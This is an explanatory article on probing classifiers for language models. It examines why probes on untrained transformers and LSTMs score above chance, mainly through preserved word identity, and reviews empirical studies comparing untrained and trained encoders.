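# Untrained transformers as control baselines for probing classifiers, and how word identity inflates probe accuracy

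## What is a probing classifier, and what is an untrained model meant to control for?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal vectors to see how well those vectors predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a verb. The language model does not change. If the probe predicts the property well on new sentences, researchers usually conclude that the model has learned something about it. To check this, many repeat the procedure on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but still has its random starting weights. The untrained model has learned nothing, so the probe's accuracy on it indicates how much of the trained model's score is possible without the model learning anything.

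Probes on untrained models score well above chance, apparently because the vectors still encode which word is at each position. Some researchers think this is exactly what the control should detect, while others see it as a reason to drop the control.

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) survey of the method's early period, traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Other groups soon applied it to machine translation systems, vectors for whole sentences and image models, mainly because these models were opaque. Older translation systems had explicit components for syntax and the new neural ones did not, so researchers wanted to know what, if anything, had replaced those components. Early researchers took low probe accuracy as a sign that the property was absent, and high accuracy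 as a sign that the vectors were of good quality or that the information in them was readable or extractable. Belinkov notes that these terms often went undefined.

### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer has an input encoding, a stack of 12 to 96 or more identical blocks (here called layers), and a final part that turns the last vectors into word predictions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*). Probing concerns the first two components.

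Before a transformer processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most entries in that vocabulary are subwords, which are frequent strings of characters that may be whole words or parts of words. In byte pair encoding, an algorithm builds the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words tend to stay whole, while longer ones are split, often into a stem and an ending. Multilingual BERT (mBERT), which appears often in the probing literature, has about 118,000 subwords for 104 languages.

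The embedding layer, which researchers also call layer 0, is a table that gives each subword its starting vector, a list of 768 numbers in mBERT. A subword gets the same vector from this table in every sentence, and the model then adds a signal for the token's position. In mBERT, the table has 92 million parameters, more than the 86 million in all 12 transformer layers together.

Each transformer layer then revises every token's vector. Its central mechanism, attention, computes a weighted sum over the vectors of other tokens, which lets information pass between positions. A small network then processes each position separately. A hidden state is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. The embedding layer gives "read" the same vector in "I read your letter yesterday" and "I read your letters every morning". The hidden states for "read" in later layers can differ, because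 attention can add information from "yesterday" or "every morning".

All of these steps depend on weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Before training, a program sets them to random values, usually close to zero, in a step called random initialisation. The untrained model turns a sentence into hidden states by the same sequence of operations as a trained model. Its weights are arbitrary, but they stay the same from one sentence to the next.

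### A probe, step by step

The sentence about the letter comes from *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* by Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), who built 247 probing tasks in 42 languages. Each example in their data consists of a sentence, a target word and a label. Here the target word is "read" and the label is "past". This example is useful because "read" is spelled the same in the present and past, so only the context shows its tense.

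For each task, Acs and colleagues drew 2,000 labelled sentences for training, 200 for tuning and 200 for testing, with no target word occurring in more than one set. They froze the language model's weights, ran every sentence through the model, and kept the vector at the last subword of the target word. A probe can take this vector from a single layer, but by default they used a weighted sum over all 12 layers and the embedding layer, and trained the sum's 13 weights along with the probe.

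Next comes the classifier. In its simplest form it is linear, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *h* is the hidden state, *A* a matrix with one row per label and *b* a list of constants. Each row of *A* gives one label a score, a weighted sum of the numbers in *h*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For two tenses and vectors of length 768, that makes 1,538 numbers to learn. A probe with one hidden layer has the form

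softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*))

where *g* sets negative values to zero (Hewitt and Liang leave out the constants for brevity). The extra step lets the probe pick up patterns that no single weighted sum can express. Acs and colleagues used such a probe with 50 units in the middle, about 40,000 parameters in all, against 178 million in mBERT. Training adjusts these parameters until the predictions fit the labels. The researchers then count how often the probe is right on the 200 test sentences.

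In Belinkov's notation, *f* is the language model, *f*ₗ(*x*) are its vectors at layer *l* for an input *x*, and *g* is the probe. The probe's accuracy depends on *f* and the data used to train it, but also on *g* and the data used to train and test it.

### Why 90% accuracy says little

On verb tense, the probe of Acs and colleagues reached 91.7% accuracy with mBERT, averaged over the languages with such a task. This is weak evidence that mBERT has learned about tense, because two simpler systems scored almost as well. FastText, an older system that builds one fixed vector per word from its character sequences and ignores the sentence, reached 90.9%. A small network that read the sentence letter by letter and was trained only on the probing data reached 90.7%. On noun case, mBERT scored lower, at 88.8%, but this is much stronger evidence of learning because fastText reached only 72.7% and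 the letter-by-letter network 78.9%.

At least four things affect a probe's accuracy. One is what the model learned in training, which is usually what the researcher wants to measure. If the hidden state at "read" contains information from "yesterday" that distinguishes past from present, the probe can use it.

Another is the information in the input word itself. "Walked" is nearly always a past tense or a participle, which can be known without a language model. The same holds for much of grammar. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that 85 to 86% of the distinct words in two standard English corpora have only one part of speech. The ambiguous words are common enough to make up more than half of running text, but most of them usually take one particular tag. A program that gives every word its most frequent tag is therefore right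 about 92% of the time, while the best systems and human annotators reach about 97%.

Word identity is information about which word or subword is at a position, regardless of its meaning, grammar or context. A vector can distinguish "walked" from all other words without being close to the vector for "talked", which is also a past-tense verb.

The probe can learn the grammar from its training labels instead of finding it in the hidden states. If the hidden states let it tell words apart, it can memorise that "walked" goes with "past", as it could any arbitrary pairing. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. They proposed control tasks, which assign each word a random label, to measure how much a probe can memorise.

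Finally, the dataset may contain an unintended shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the labels without requiring the property the probe is meant to detect. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a recent example in probes trained to predict the proficiency of foreign-language learners. On texts from the same collections as the training data, the probes scored 0.141 higher than a baseline on a measure of agreement with a maximum of 1. On texts from other collections, the difference shrank to 0.043. The paper attributes this to the probes relying on the language and topic of the texts, which happened to correlate with proficiency in the training collections. In a part-of-speech or tense dataset, word identity can be the shortcut.

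No baseline can show that the model uses the probed information when it predicts words, even where probe accuracy clearly reflects learning. Belinkov counts this among the main weaknesses of probing, and cites experiments in which erasing a property that probes predicted accurately from the vectors did not always cause a large loss in the model's own performance.

### Majority and word-only baselines

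The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. It averages 41.0% over the 247 tasks of Acs and colleagues. It can be much higher in a single task, because they allowed one label to be up to three times as frequent as another. With two labels at that ratio, the baseline is 75%.

The word-only baseline, which gives each word its most frequent label in the training data, is more demanding. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, call it the "word-conditional most frequent class". It scored 89.9% on English parts of speech, with 45 possible labels. On supertags, which describe a word's role in its sentence in much finer detail and have 1,327 possible labels, it still scored 71.6%. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives words that do not occur in the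 training data the most frequent label overall.

For "read", such a table holds a single entry, say "past", and is wrong on every present-tense sentence, while for "walked" it is almost always right. Its overall accuracy depends heavily on how the data are split into training and test sets. Acs and colleagues used different target words in the two sets, so a table of whole words would have no entry for any test word and its accuracy would drop to the majority baseline. Endings such as "-ed" recur in both sets, however, so a probe that reads the last subword can use them even on verbs absent from its training data.

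For properties of a whole text, the counterpart is a classifier that sees only the words or characters. Papers from late 2026 use it routinely. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for unsafe prompts with the same kind of classifier trained on word counts or on short character sequences, which did best. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for authorship, adds 14 surface statistics, such as text length and punctuation, and a probe on the text's average embedding before any layer has processed it. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) names word identity as a possible confound and includes layer 0 among its baselines.

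An untrained model is still necessary alongside a word-only baseline because it has access to context, which a table of words lacks. Its random attention crudely mixes vectors from neighbouring positions, and a probe may find something useful in the mixture. Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks, which were of an older type than the transformer, beat the word-only baseline at predicting parts of speech when the probe had all the training data.

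### Fully random and random-layers models

An untrained model is an appealing control because it differs from the trained model only in its weights. The tokenizer, architecture, vector length, labelled sentences and probe are all the same. Zhang and Bowman included an untrained network for this reason, to study the effect of training itself. If word identity, the labels and the quirks of the dataset contribute equally to both models' probe scores, subtracting the untrained model's score from the trained model's leaves the part that comes from learning. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that these contributions are equal.

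An untrained model also differs from random vectors. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) compares a probe on BERT with one on artificial vectors that have the same length and variance but carry no linguistic information. That comparison can expose a probe that succeeds because the labels are imbalanced or because it has memorised training examples. But the random vectors also remove word identity, which an untrained model keeps by giving "walked" the same starting vector each time the word appears.

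Researchers use two forms of the control. In a fully random model, every weight is random, including those in the embedding layer. Comparing it with the trained model shows how much of the probe's accuracy depends on training any part of the model. A random-layers model keeps the trained embedding layer but has random weights in all later layers. Comparing it with the trained model shows how much training the later layers adds beyond the trained word vectors. The random-layers model is normally the harder baseline to beat, because training can place grammatically similar words near each other in the embedding layer, which can help even a simple probe.

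For mBERT, Acs and colleagues report average probe accuracies of 67.0% for the fully random model, 73.5% for the random-layers model and 90.4% for the trained one. Keeping the trained embedding layer under random layers therefore adds 6.5 points, and training the layers adds another 16.9. The largest gain is the 26 points between the majority baseline of 41.0% and the fully random model, and it requires no training of the language model.

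Acs and colleagues attribute this step mostly to word identity, partly because scrambling the word order hardly changes the untrained models' scores. They argue that a probe on an untrained model may pick up only low-level patterns of this kind, whereas a trained model provides more abstract information. They decided not to use the untrained model as a baseline because they thought it could mislead.

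One can accept the explanation without accepting the verdict, though. A researcher who wants to know what a model has learned beyond word identity has good reason to want a baseline that scores through word identity. But subtracting the baseline's score isolates that learning only if word identity contributes equally to the untrained and trained scores. The subtraction removes too much if training makes individual words harder to recover from the hidden states, and too little if training makes them easier to recover.

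*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024) uses this control on systems that turn a set of facts into text. Its probes predict from a system's vectors which facts the text will leave out. When the encoder, the component that computes those vectors, was given random weights, balanced accuracy fell to an average of 0.49 over five random seeds, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. The paper treats the drop as proof that its results do not rest on word identity alone. That reading is reasonable, but it assumes that the probe could have recovered the words from the random encoder. Accuracy would also fall to chance if the words did predict omissions but the random layers had made them too hard to extract.

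## Why does an untrained transformer still reveal which word it was given?

An untrained transformer reveals its input words because every subword starts with its own random vector, and the random layers mix in little from the rest of the sentence. The amount they mix in depends on the size of the random weights and on the architecture. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate for BERT-base, the 12-layer English model with vectors of length 768.

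### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal

In a fully random BERT-base, the embedding layer assigns 768 random numbers to each of 30,522 subwords. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Computing it involves adding 768 products with random signs, which mostly cancel. For independent random vectors of length *d*, the cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.036 for *d* = 768. Nearly all pairs of subwords therefore have a cosine between −0.11 and 0.11. Even the most similar of the 466 million pairs should only reach about 0.2.

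The untrained embedding table distinguishes words but contains no information about grammar, so the vector for "walked" is no closer to that of "talked" than to that of "seven".

BERT adds two vectors to the subword's vector before the first layer. One encodes the token's position, and the other, the segment vector, encodes which of two input passages the token belongs to. The variances of independent vectors add (variance here means the average squared size of a vector's numbers). All three vectors come from tables with the same initial scale, so each supplies about a third of the sum's variance. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

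### The residual connection carries the word upward

Each BERT layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (the small network that processes each position separately). Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the attention part as

new *x* = LN(ATTN(*x*) + *x*)

where LN is layer normalisation. The "+ *x*" is the residual connection. It copies the token's existing vector past the attention step, so attention can only add to the vector and never replaces it. The feed-forward network has a residual connection of its own.

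Without residual connections, word identity would soon disappear. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis et al., 2022) cites a 2021 proof by Dong and colleagues that random attention layers without these connections drive all the token vectors in a sequence towards a single vector, at a rate doubly exponential in depth. This is called rank collapse, and a probe could not recover individual words from the resulting vectors.

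### How much context does one layer add?

The estimate below uses the initial settings of a widely used BERT implementation. Its documentation, Hugging Face's *BERT*, lists 12 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism, each working with vectors of length 64), 3,072 units in each feed-forward network and a standard deviation of 0.02 for the initial weights. The initialisation code published on Hugging Face also sets all additive constants to zero and leaves layer normalisation as a plain rescaling. The estimate assumes independent, normally distributed weights, independent word vectors and a sentence of 20 tokens.

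Attention first computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. Each number in a query is a weighted sum of 768 inputs with variance 1, so its variance is

768 × 0.02² = 0.307

and the same holds for keys. The score between two tokens is the sum of 64 query-key products, divided by √64. Each product has variance 0.307², so the score has variance

64 × 0.307² / 64 = 0.094

and a standard deviation of 0.307. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If all the scores were equal, each of the 20 tokens would get a weight of 5%. With this spread, about two thirds of the weights fall between 3.5% and 6.5%. Random attention is therefore close to a plain average over the sentence.

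Before and after averaging, attention multiplies the vectors by two further random matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix. Each multiplies the variance by 0.307, so together they reduce it to 9.4%. Averaging reduces it much more, because the vectors of different words point in unrelated directions and do not reinforce one another. Each word enters the average with a weight of 1/20, and so with 1/400 of its variance. The 19 other words together contribute

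0.094 × 19/400 = 0.0045

or about 0.45% of the variance of the word's own part, which the residual connection passes on at full strength. The position and segment vectors do not change this ratio, because it compares words only with words.

Work on transformers at initialisation supports both steps. Noci and colleagues assume exactly uniform attention in their theory. They prove that this assumption becomes correct as the dimension of the query and key vectors grows, and their simulations closely match the theory at a dimension of about 512. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced random attention with a plain average and got almost the same similarities between tokens at every depth.

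The formula of Noci and colleagues for the growth of token vectors also extends the estimate to deeper layers. In the notation used here, the variance from the sentence average, relative to that of the word's own part, is

((1 + *a*)^*L* − 1) / *n*

after *L* layers, where *n* is the number of tokens and *a* the factor by which attention's matrices multiply the variance, here 0.094. One layer gives 0.47%, slightly more than before because the average includes the word itself. Twelve layers give 9.8%. The growth is faster than linear because every token receives nearly the same average, which makes the average itself stronger in the next layer. The formula leaves out layer normalisation and treats the feed-forward networks as linear, so the 9.8% is only a rough figure. But it suggests that even at the top of an untrained BERT-base, a word's own part has about ten times the variance of everything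 attention has added from the words of the sentence.

Trained models mix more of the context into each token's vector. For trained BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues estimate that the value and output matrices together scale a vector's length by 0.88, averaged over layers, compared with √0.094, or 0.31, for an untrained model. They also calculate the context's share, which is the length of its contribution divided by the summed lengths of its contribution and the token's own. This share averages 18.8% on Wikipedia passages. For an untrained model and 20 tokens, the estimate above gives about 6%, leaving out the segment vector that all the tokens share. So even in the trained model, the token's own vector contributes much more to an attention step than the context does, on average.

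### The result depends on small initial weights

Larger weights could change the outcome considerably. Noci and colleagues mainly analyse a common initialisation in which the attention matrices preserve variance, so *a* = 1. The formula then gives (2¹² − 1)/20, or about 200, after 12 layers. The sentence average would have about 200 times the variance of the word's own part, making the word very hard to identify with a probe.

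They recommend multiplying what each layer adds by a factor proportional to 1/√*L*. For 12 layers, 1/√12 is 0.29, and BERT-base's default weights happen to give 0.31 for attention. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also reports that very small initial weights prevent rank collapse in models that, like BERT, normalise after the residual connection. However, *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) found that such models do collapse at large depths if they consist only of attention layers.

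Whether attention is uniform also depends on the scale of the initial query and key weights. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) criticises earlier theories for simplifying attention in a way that fails when these weights are large. In BERT-base, doubling their standard deviation to 0.04 would quadruple the spread of the attention scores to 1.2, and some words would then get several times the average attention weight. An untrained control with a different initialisation may therefore preserve much less word identity.

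### What the feed-forward networks do to the word

The random feed-forward networks change a token's vector more than attention does. By the same arithmetic, each one adds a vector with about 13% of the variance of its input. After 12 layers of these additions, the direct copy of the starting vector accounts for less than a quarter of the total variance.

The feed-forward networks in an untrained transformer add to a token's vector without erasing the word, because they process each position separately. Each network's output depends on the token's own vector, so "walked" gets nearly the same addition every time it occurs in the same position. Most of what builds up on top of the original vector is therefore a random but repeatable transformation of it. A linear function of the input explains about 70% of the variance of each addition, so a linear probe can use that part directly.

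### Why word order barely matters

An average doesn't depend on order, so scrambling a sentence barely changes the average that attention adds to each word. Each word keeps its own vector, and the position vectors are paired with different words, but their sum stays the same. Only the small deviations from uniform attention depend on word order, and they affect a contribution that is below 1% of the word's variance in the first layer.

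Scrambling the word order changes the position vector attached to each word. At the input, this vector has as much variance as the word's vector. The position vectors are also random and nearly orthogonal, so a probe can read a token's position about as easily as its identity. This can help when position predicts the label, for instance if the subject of a sentence tends to come first. Scrambling breaks that link, so accuracy should drop slightly even if the probe used no information about neighbouring words.

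This reasoning applies to models in which each token attends to the whole sentence, as in BERT. In GPT-style models, a token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so scrambling the sentence changes which words are in the average. The size of the average also reveals the token's position. Li and colleagues show that the variance of attention's output shrinks as 1/*i* at position *i*, because the output averages *i* vectors. The first token stands out most because its vector isn't averaged with any others.

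### How a probe turns random vectors into labels

The random vector for "walked" contains no information about tense, so the probe has to learn the tense from its training labels. Suppose it must learn "past" or "present" for 200 verbs. A crude method is to add the vectors of all the past-tense verbs and subtract those of all the present-tense verbs. The resulting vector can serve as the probe's weights.

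Suppose a probe separates 200 verbs into two classes using a weight vector that adds the random 768-dimensional vectors of one class and subtracts those of the other. To classify "walked", the probe takes the dot product of this weight vector with the vector for "walked" and checks the sign. If all the verb vectors have length 1, the verb's own term contributes exactly 1 toward the correct sign. The other 199 contribute small random overlaps, whose sum has a standard deviation of √(199/768), or 0.51. The sign is therefore correct for about 97% of the verbs. This works just as well if the labels are arbitrary, as in the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang.

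Training does better than this, because it can adjust the weights to cancel the overlaps. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the limit. He counted the ways of splitting *N* points into two groups with a flat boundary through the origin. If the points are in general position, which random vectors almost certainly are, the probability that such a boundary can reproduce a random two-way labelling is

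2^−(*N*−1) × Σ C(*N*−1, *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *d*−1

where C(*N*−1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *N*−1. At *N* = 2*d* this is exactly one half. For *d* = 768, that means 1,536 words, or two more if the probe also has an additive constant. The transition is sharp. A linear probe can fit almost any random labelling of 1,400 words and almost none of 1,700.

In practice, this limit is only approximate. A probe can score well without fitting every word, and one with a hidden layer, like that of Acs and colleagues, can memorise more. But each occurrence of a word has a different position and slightly different context, which add noise and make words harder to memorise. The limit is still not far from the size of a real dataset, as the training sets of Acs and colleagues contain at most 2,000 target words per task.

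Memorising helps only with vectors the probe was trained on. A subword that never occurred in the probe's training data has a random vector almost orthogonal to all the others, so the probe's prediction for it is close to chance. If the training and test sets contain different words, the probe therefore depends on recurring subwords such as "-ed", or on a trained embedding layer.

### Untrained LSTMs mix words in order

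Some of the earlier evidence on untrained models comes from long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which handle context differently. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a memory vector at each step:

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × input from the current step

Here *f* and *i* are gates, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current word and its own previous output. With small random weights and no additive constants, both are close to 0.5, so each step roughly halves what remains of earlier words. The previous word therefore contributes about a quarter as much variance as the current word, the one before it about a sixteenth, and all the earlier words together about a third. In BERT-base, the corresponding figure after one layer was 0.45%.

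An untrained LSTM also preserves some word order. Nearer words affect the memory vector more, and earlier words pass through more random matrices, so swapping two neighbouring words changes the vector. A probe can learn, for example, that a word following "the" is probably a noun. This is consistent with Zhang and Bowman's finding that their untrained LSTMs could beat the word-only baseline. Results from untrained LSTMs therefore do not directly apply to untrained transformers.

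### Do untrained transformers contain more than word identity?

As the arithmetic implies, an untrained transformer's hidden states contain the word's position and a faint average of the sentence, as well as the word's identity. Two lines of research suggest that random layers can do more than this.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers of small GPT-style transformers at their random starting weights. They trained only the embeddings, including those for position, and the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a prediction. The models had two layers and vectors of length 1,024, and the four main tasks were:

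- adding two numbers modulo 199
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a string of parentheses is balanced

The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random starts.

| Task | Only output layer trained | Embeddings and output layer trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
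| Finding a marked value | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The third column shows that random layers can do more than pass words along. With suitable embeddings, they perform computations that combine several tokens. In Zhong and Andreas's explanation, which they call subspace selection, training arranges the embeddings so that the model's vectors stay within a few dimensions where the random layers already compute the right function. For modular addition, the embeddings of the numbers formed a circle, as they do in fully trained models. In the marked-value task, the random attention heads concentrated on the relevant tokens, so random attention is close to uniform only when the input vectors are random too.

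The model with frozen layers was much worse at memorising arbitrary pairings of numbers: it learned 4.5% of them, while the fully trained model learned 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a model with frozen layers and vectors of length 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained model with vectors of length 32. The stories generated by the model with frozen layers were largely grammatical but made little sense.

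The second column is more relevant to probing, because a probe on a fully random model also reads fixed random layers on top of fixed random embeddings, and only the readout is trained. In this setting, the models failed at most of the tasks. The output layer for modular addition memorised some of its training examples, getting 47.9% of them right but only 0.4% of the new ones, which is about the rate of guessing among 199 numbers.

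The exception is the parentheses task, where training the output layer alone gave 92.3% accuracy. Every input consists of the same two symbols, so the identity of the last one gives little information about whether the string is balanced. The hidden state must therefore contain something about the rest of the string. This may be the average that random attention computes, which reflects the proportion of opening parentheses. Many strings can be classified correctly by checking whether they have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. An untrained transformer can give a probe some information about which other tokens are in the input, even if it gives little about their order.

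A random-layers model falls between these cases. Its embeddings were trained to work with layers that the control has replaced with random ones. There is no particular reason to expect the embeddings to lie in a subspace where the random layers compute something useful, and the experiments did not test whether they do.

Li and colleagues found a different kind of structure in untrained GPT-2-style models. When they fed the models random inputs, the final hidden states of unrelated sequences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.46. The average was 0.25 with only the feed-forward networks and practically zero with only attention.

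They trace the effect to GELU, the activation function inside the feed-forward networks, which lets positive numbers through and suppresses most negative ones. Its outputs are therefore positive on average, and the next random matrix turns this average into the same vector for every token. If the inputs are unrelated, this constant part accounts for about 11% of the variance of a network's output, by the arithmetic used above for BERT. Applying the same arithmetic through 12 layers of the GPT-2 design gives a predicted cosine of 0.24, close to the measured 0.25. Attention then strengthens the shared direction because it averages across tokens, which preserves what they have in common and cancels much of what distinguishes them.

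The shared direction does not explain why probes on untrained models score above chance, because it contains no information about the input. It depends on the random seed, and Li and colleagues could still detect traces of it after training. A probe's additive constant can cancel it, and a cosine of 0.46 leaves a little over half of the variance to distinguish inputs.

The GPT-2 design also has smaller embeddings than BERT relative to what attention adds, and this matters more for probing. BERT normalises its embeddings before the first layer, which makes them large, whereas the models of Li and colleagues leave them at their initial standard deviation of 0.02 and normalise only the copy that goes into attention. For the 20th token of a text, the same calculation shows that after one layer the 19 earlier words together contribute about 47% as much variance as the word itself, compared with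 0.45% in BERT-base, even though these models start with smaller output matrices. The word itself is still easy to identify because each earlier word contributes only about 2.5%. But in a short text, an untrained GPT-2 gives a probe far more information about the surrounding words than an untrained BERT does, so a result about word identity in one may not hold for the other.

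## How close did untrained encoders come to trained ones in the first studies?

When probes had plenty of labelled data, untrained encoders (networks that turn a sentence into vectors) often came within a few points of trained ones. In the most detailed early study, from 2018, the best trained encoder led by about 3 points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the labels, both gaps grew to more than 20 points. Nearly all of these encoders were LSTMs, which mix far more of the neighbouring words into each hidden state than an untrained BERT does.

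### Reading out from fixed random networks

Training only a small readout on top of a random network is a much older idea than probing. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) traces it to networks of the early 1960s whose first layer had fixed random weights. A later version for sequences, reservoir computing, feeds the input step by step into a fixed random network called the reservoir and trains only a linear function that turns the reservoir's state into a prediction. In an echo state network, a common type of reservoir, the effect of earlier inputs gradually fades. Researchers have applied such networks to speech recognition and, since about 2006, to learning grammatical structure.

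A probe on an untrained LSTM has the same design, and Zhang and Bowman place their method in this tradition. In reservoir computing, a high score means that the reservoir transforms its input in a useful way, and nobody infers that it has learned the task. But a high score from an untrained encoder in a probing study casts doubt on what the trained model's score means.

### Sentence vectors from untrained encoders

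Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, each with 100,000 training sentences, in which a probe predicts a property of a sentence from a single vector. Their strongest encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, which combines two LSTMs that read the sentence in opposite directions. It produces one vector per sentence by taking the largest value in each dimension across all word positions.

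They trained copies of this encoder on several objectives, such as translation, and left one copy untrained. All copies used the same trained fastText word vectors, so the untrained one resembles a random-layers model. The table shows accuracies on seven of the ten tasks for the untrained encoder, a plain average of the word vectors, and an encoder trained to translate English into French.

| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Translation LSTM |
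|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs in the sentence | 91.6% | 88.8% | 58.3% |
| Tense of the main verb | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Number of the subject | 82.1% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 68.1% | 71.8% | 81.9% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 37.1% | 46.2% | 51.7% |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.8% | 70.6% | 73.7% |
| Whether a random word replaces a noun or verb | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.2% |

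The untrained encoder averages 74.9% over all ten tasks, and the translation encoder averages 76.3%. The gap is this small because the untrained encoder leads by 30 points on the first task. On the other nine, the translation encoder leads by an average of 4.9 points.

Learning to translate therefore made individual words much harder to recover from this encoder's vectors. In such a case, subtracting the untrained score from the trained one removes too much. But the effect depends on how the encoder builds its sentence vector. When the LSTM output its final state instead of the maximum over positions, the untrained version identified the word in 43.8% of sentences and the translation version in 55.6%. An untrained convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words through a sliding window, identified it in 17.1%.

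The random layers may contribute little to the tense scores. Conneau and colleagues made sure that no target verb occurred in both training and test sentences. But in 95.2% of the test sentences, the target's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could infer it from other verbs. FastText's vectors already encode tense, and a plain average of them scored as well as either LSTM.

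Conneau and colleagues concluded that the LSTM architecture must contain "priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". Their most surprising evidence came from the replaced-word task, in which the probe must detect when a word has been replaced with one that doesn't fit, such as "a spoonful" for "a ploy". The untrained encoder reached 73.3%, matching nearly all the trained ones. In a preliminary comparison, though, its mistakes were very different from those of human judges. It classified 83% of the sentences as modified, when only about half were.

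Wieting and Kiela did not reproduce this result. Their random LSTM scored 49.7% on the replaced-word task, which is chance, and 55.2% on swapped neighbours. The original score may come from padding, the filler symbols added to make all the sentences in a batch the same length. Wieting and Kiela found that InferSent, an earlier encoder of the same design, had included the padding when taking the maximum over positions, which significantly affected performance. The original results fit this explanation. Most of the LSTMs that used the maximum scored about 73% on the task, trained or not, while those that used the final state scored between 49% and 56%.

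Wieting and Kiela also compared random and trained encoders on ten practical tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews or whether two sentences are paraphrases. The best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, an encoder that had taken about a month to train. All the random encoders used trained word vectors, which were newer than SkipThought's, and Wieting and Kiela attribute most of the performance to these vectors. They also quote a more sombre reading of such results from two machine-learning researchers, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, that a problem is trivial if even random features can solve it.

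Part of the random encoders' advantage over plain word vectors came from producing longer vectors. Using a random matrix to expand the word vectors from 300 numbers to 4,096, without any LSTM, raised accuracy on classifying questions by type from 81.5% to 88.8%. A longer vector gives the classifier more parameters to fit. An untrained copy of the model controls for this because its vectors are the same length as the trained model's.

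### The tagging experiments of Zhang and Bowman

Zhang and Bowman probed individual words instead of whole sentences. They trained LSTMs on translation, next-word prediction, next-sentence prediction and reproducing the input. Their main encoders had two layers, with 500 units for each reading direction. Their untrained encoder was fully random, unlike that of Conneau and colleagues. All its weights, including those of the embedding layer, were random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1.

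The probe, a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, predicted the part of speech or the supertag of each word in newspaper text. To see how much the results depended on labelled data, Zhang and Bowman trained it on 100%, 10% and 1% of the training sentences. The whole dataset has about 50,000 sentences, so the smallest training set had at most about 500.

The table compares the untrained encoder with a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences. Layer 0 is the embedding layer. Layer 1 is the first LSTM layer, the better of the untrained encoder's two LSTM layers. The language model's results are from its best layer.

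| Task and share of labels | Word-only baseline | Untrained, layer 0 | Untrained, layer 1 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 88.3% | 90.5% | 96.1% |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
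| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 59.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

With all the labels, the untrained encoder's gain over the word-only baseline was more than half the language model's on both tasks. It still made about twice as many errors as the language model. With 1% of the labels, the untrained encoder's first layer fell below the word-only baseline on both tasks. The language model lost only about 2 points on part-of-speech tagging and still scored higher than the untrained encoder did with all the labels.

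The sharp drop would be expected if the probe on the untrained encoder memorises words, because it then needs labelled examples of each one. With trained embeddings, what the probe learns about one verb can carry over to others. The language model's embedding layer alone reached 89.7% on parts of speech with 1% of the labels, about 10 points more than random embeddings, so much of the model's advantage with few labels came from its word vectors. On supertags, the trained embeddings reached only 67.5%, and most of the language model's lead came from the later layers.

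With 1% of the labels, probes predicted parts of speech more accurately from the untrained encoder's embedding layer than from its first LSTM layer. In the LSTM layer, a word's vector also varies with its neighbours, and a probe with few examples struggles to separate the word from this variation. With more labels, the probe can use the variation.

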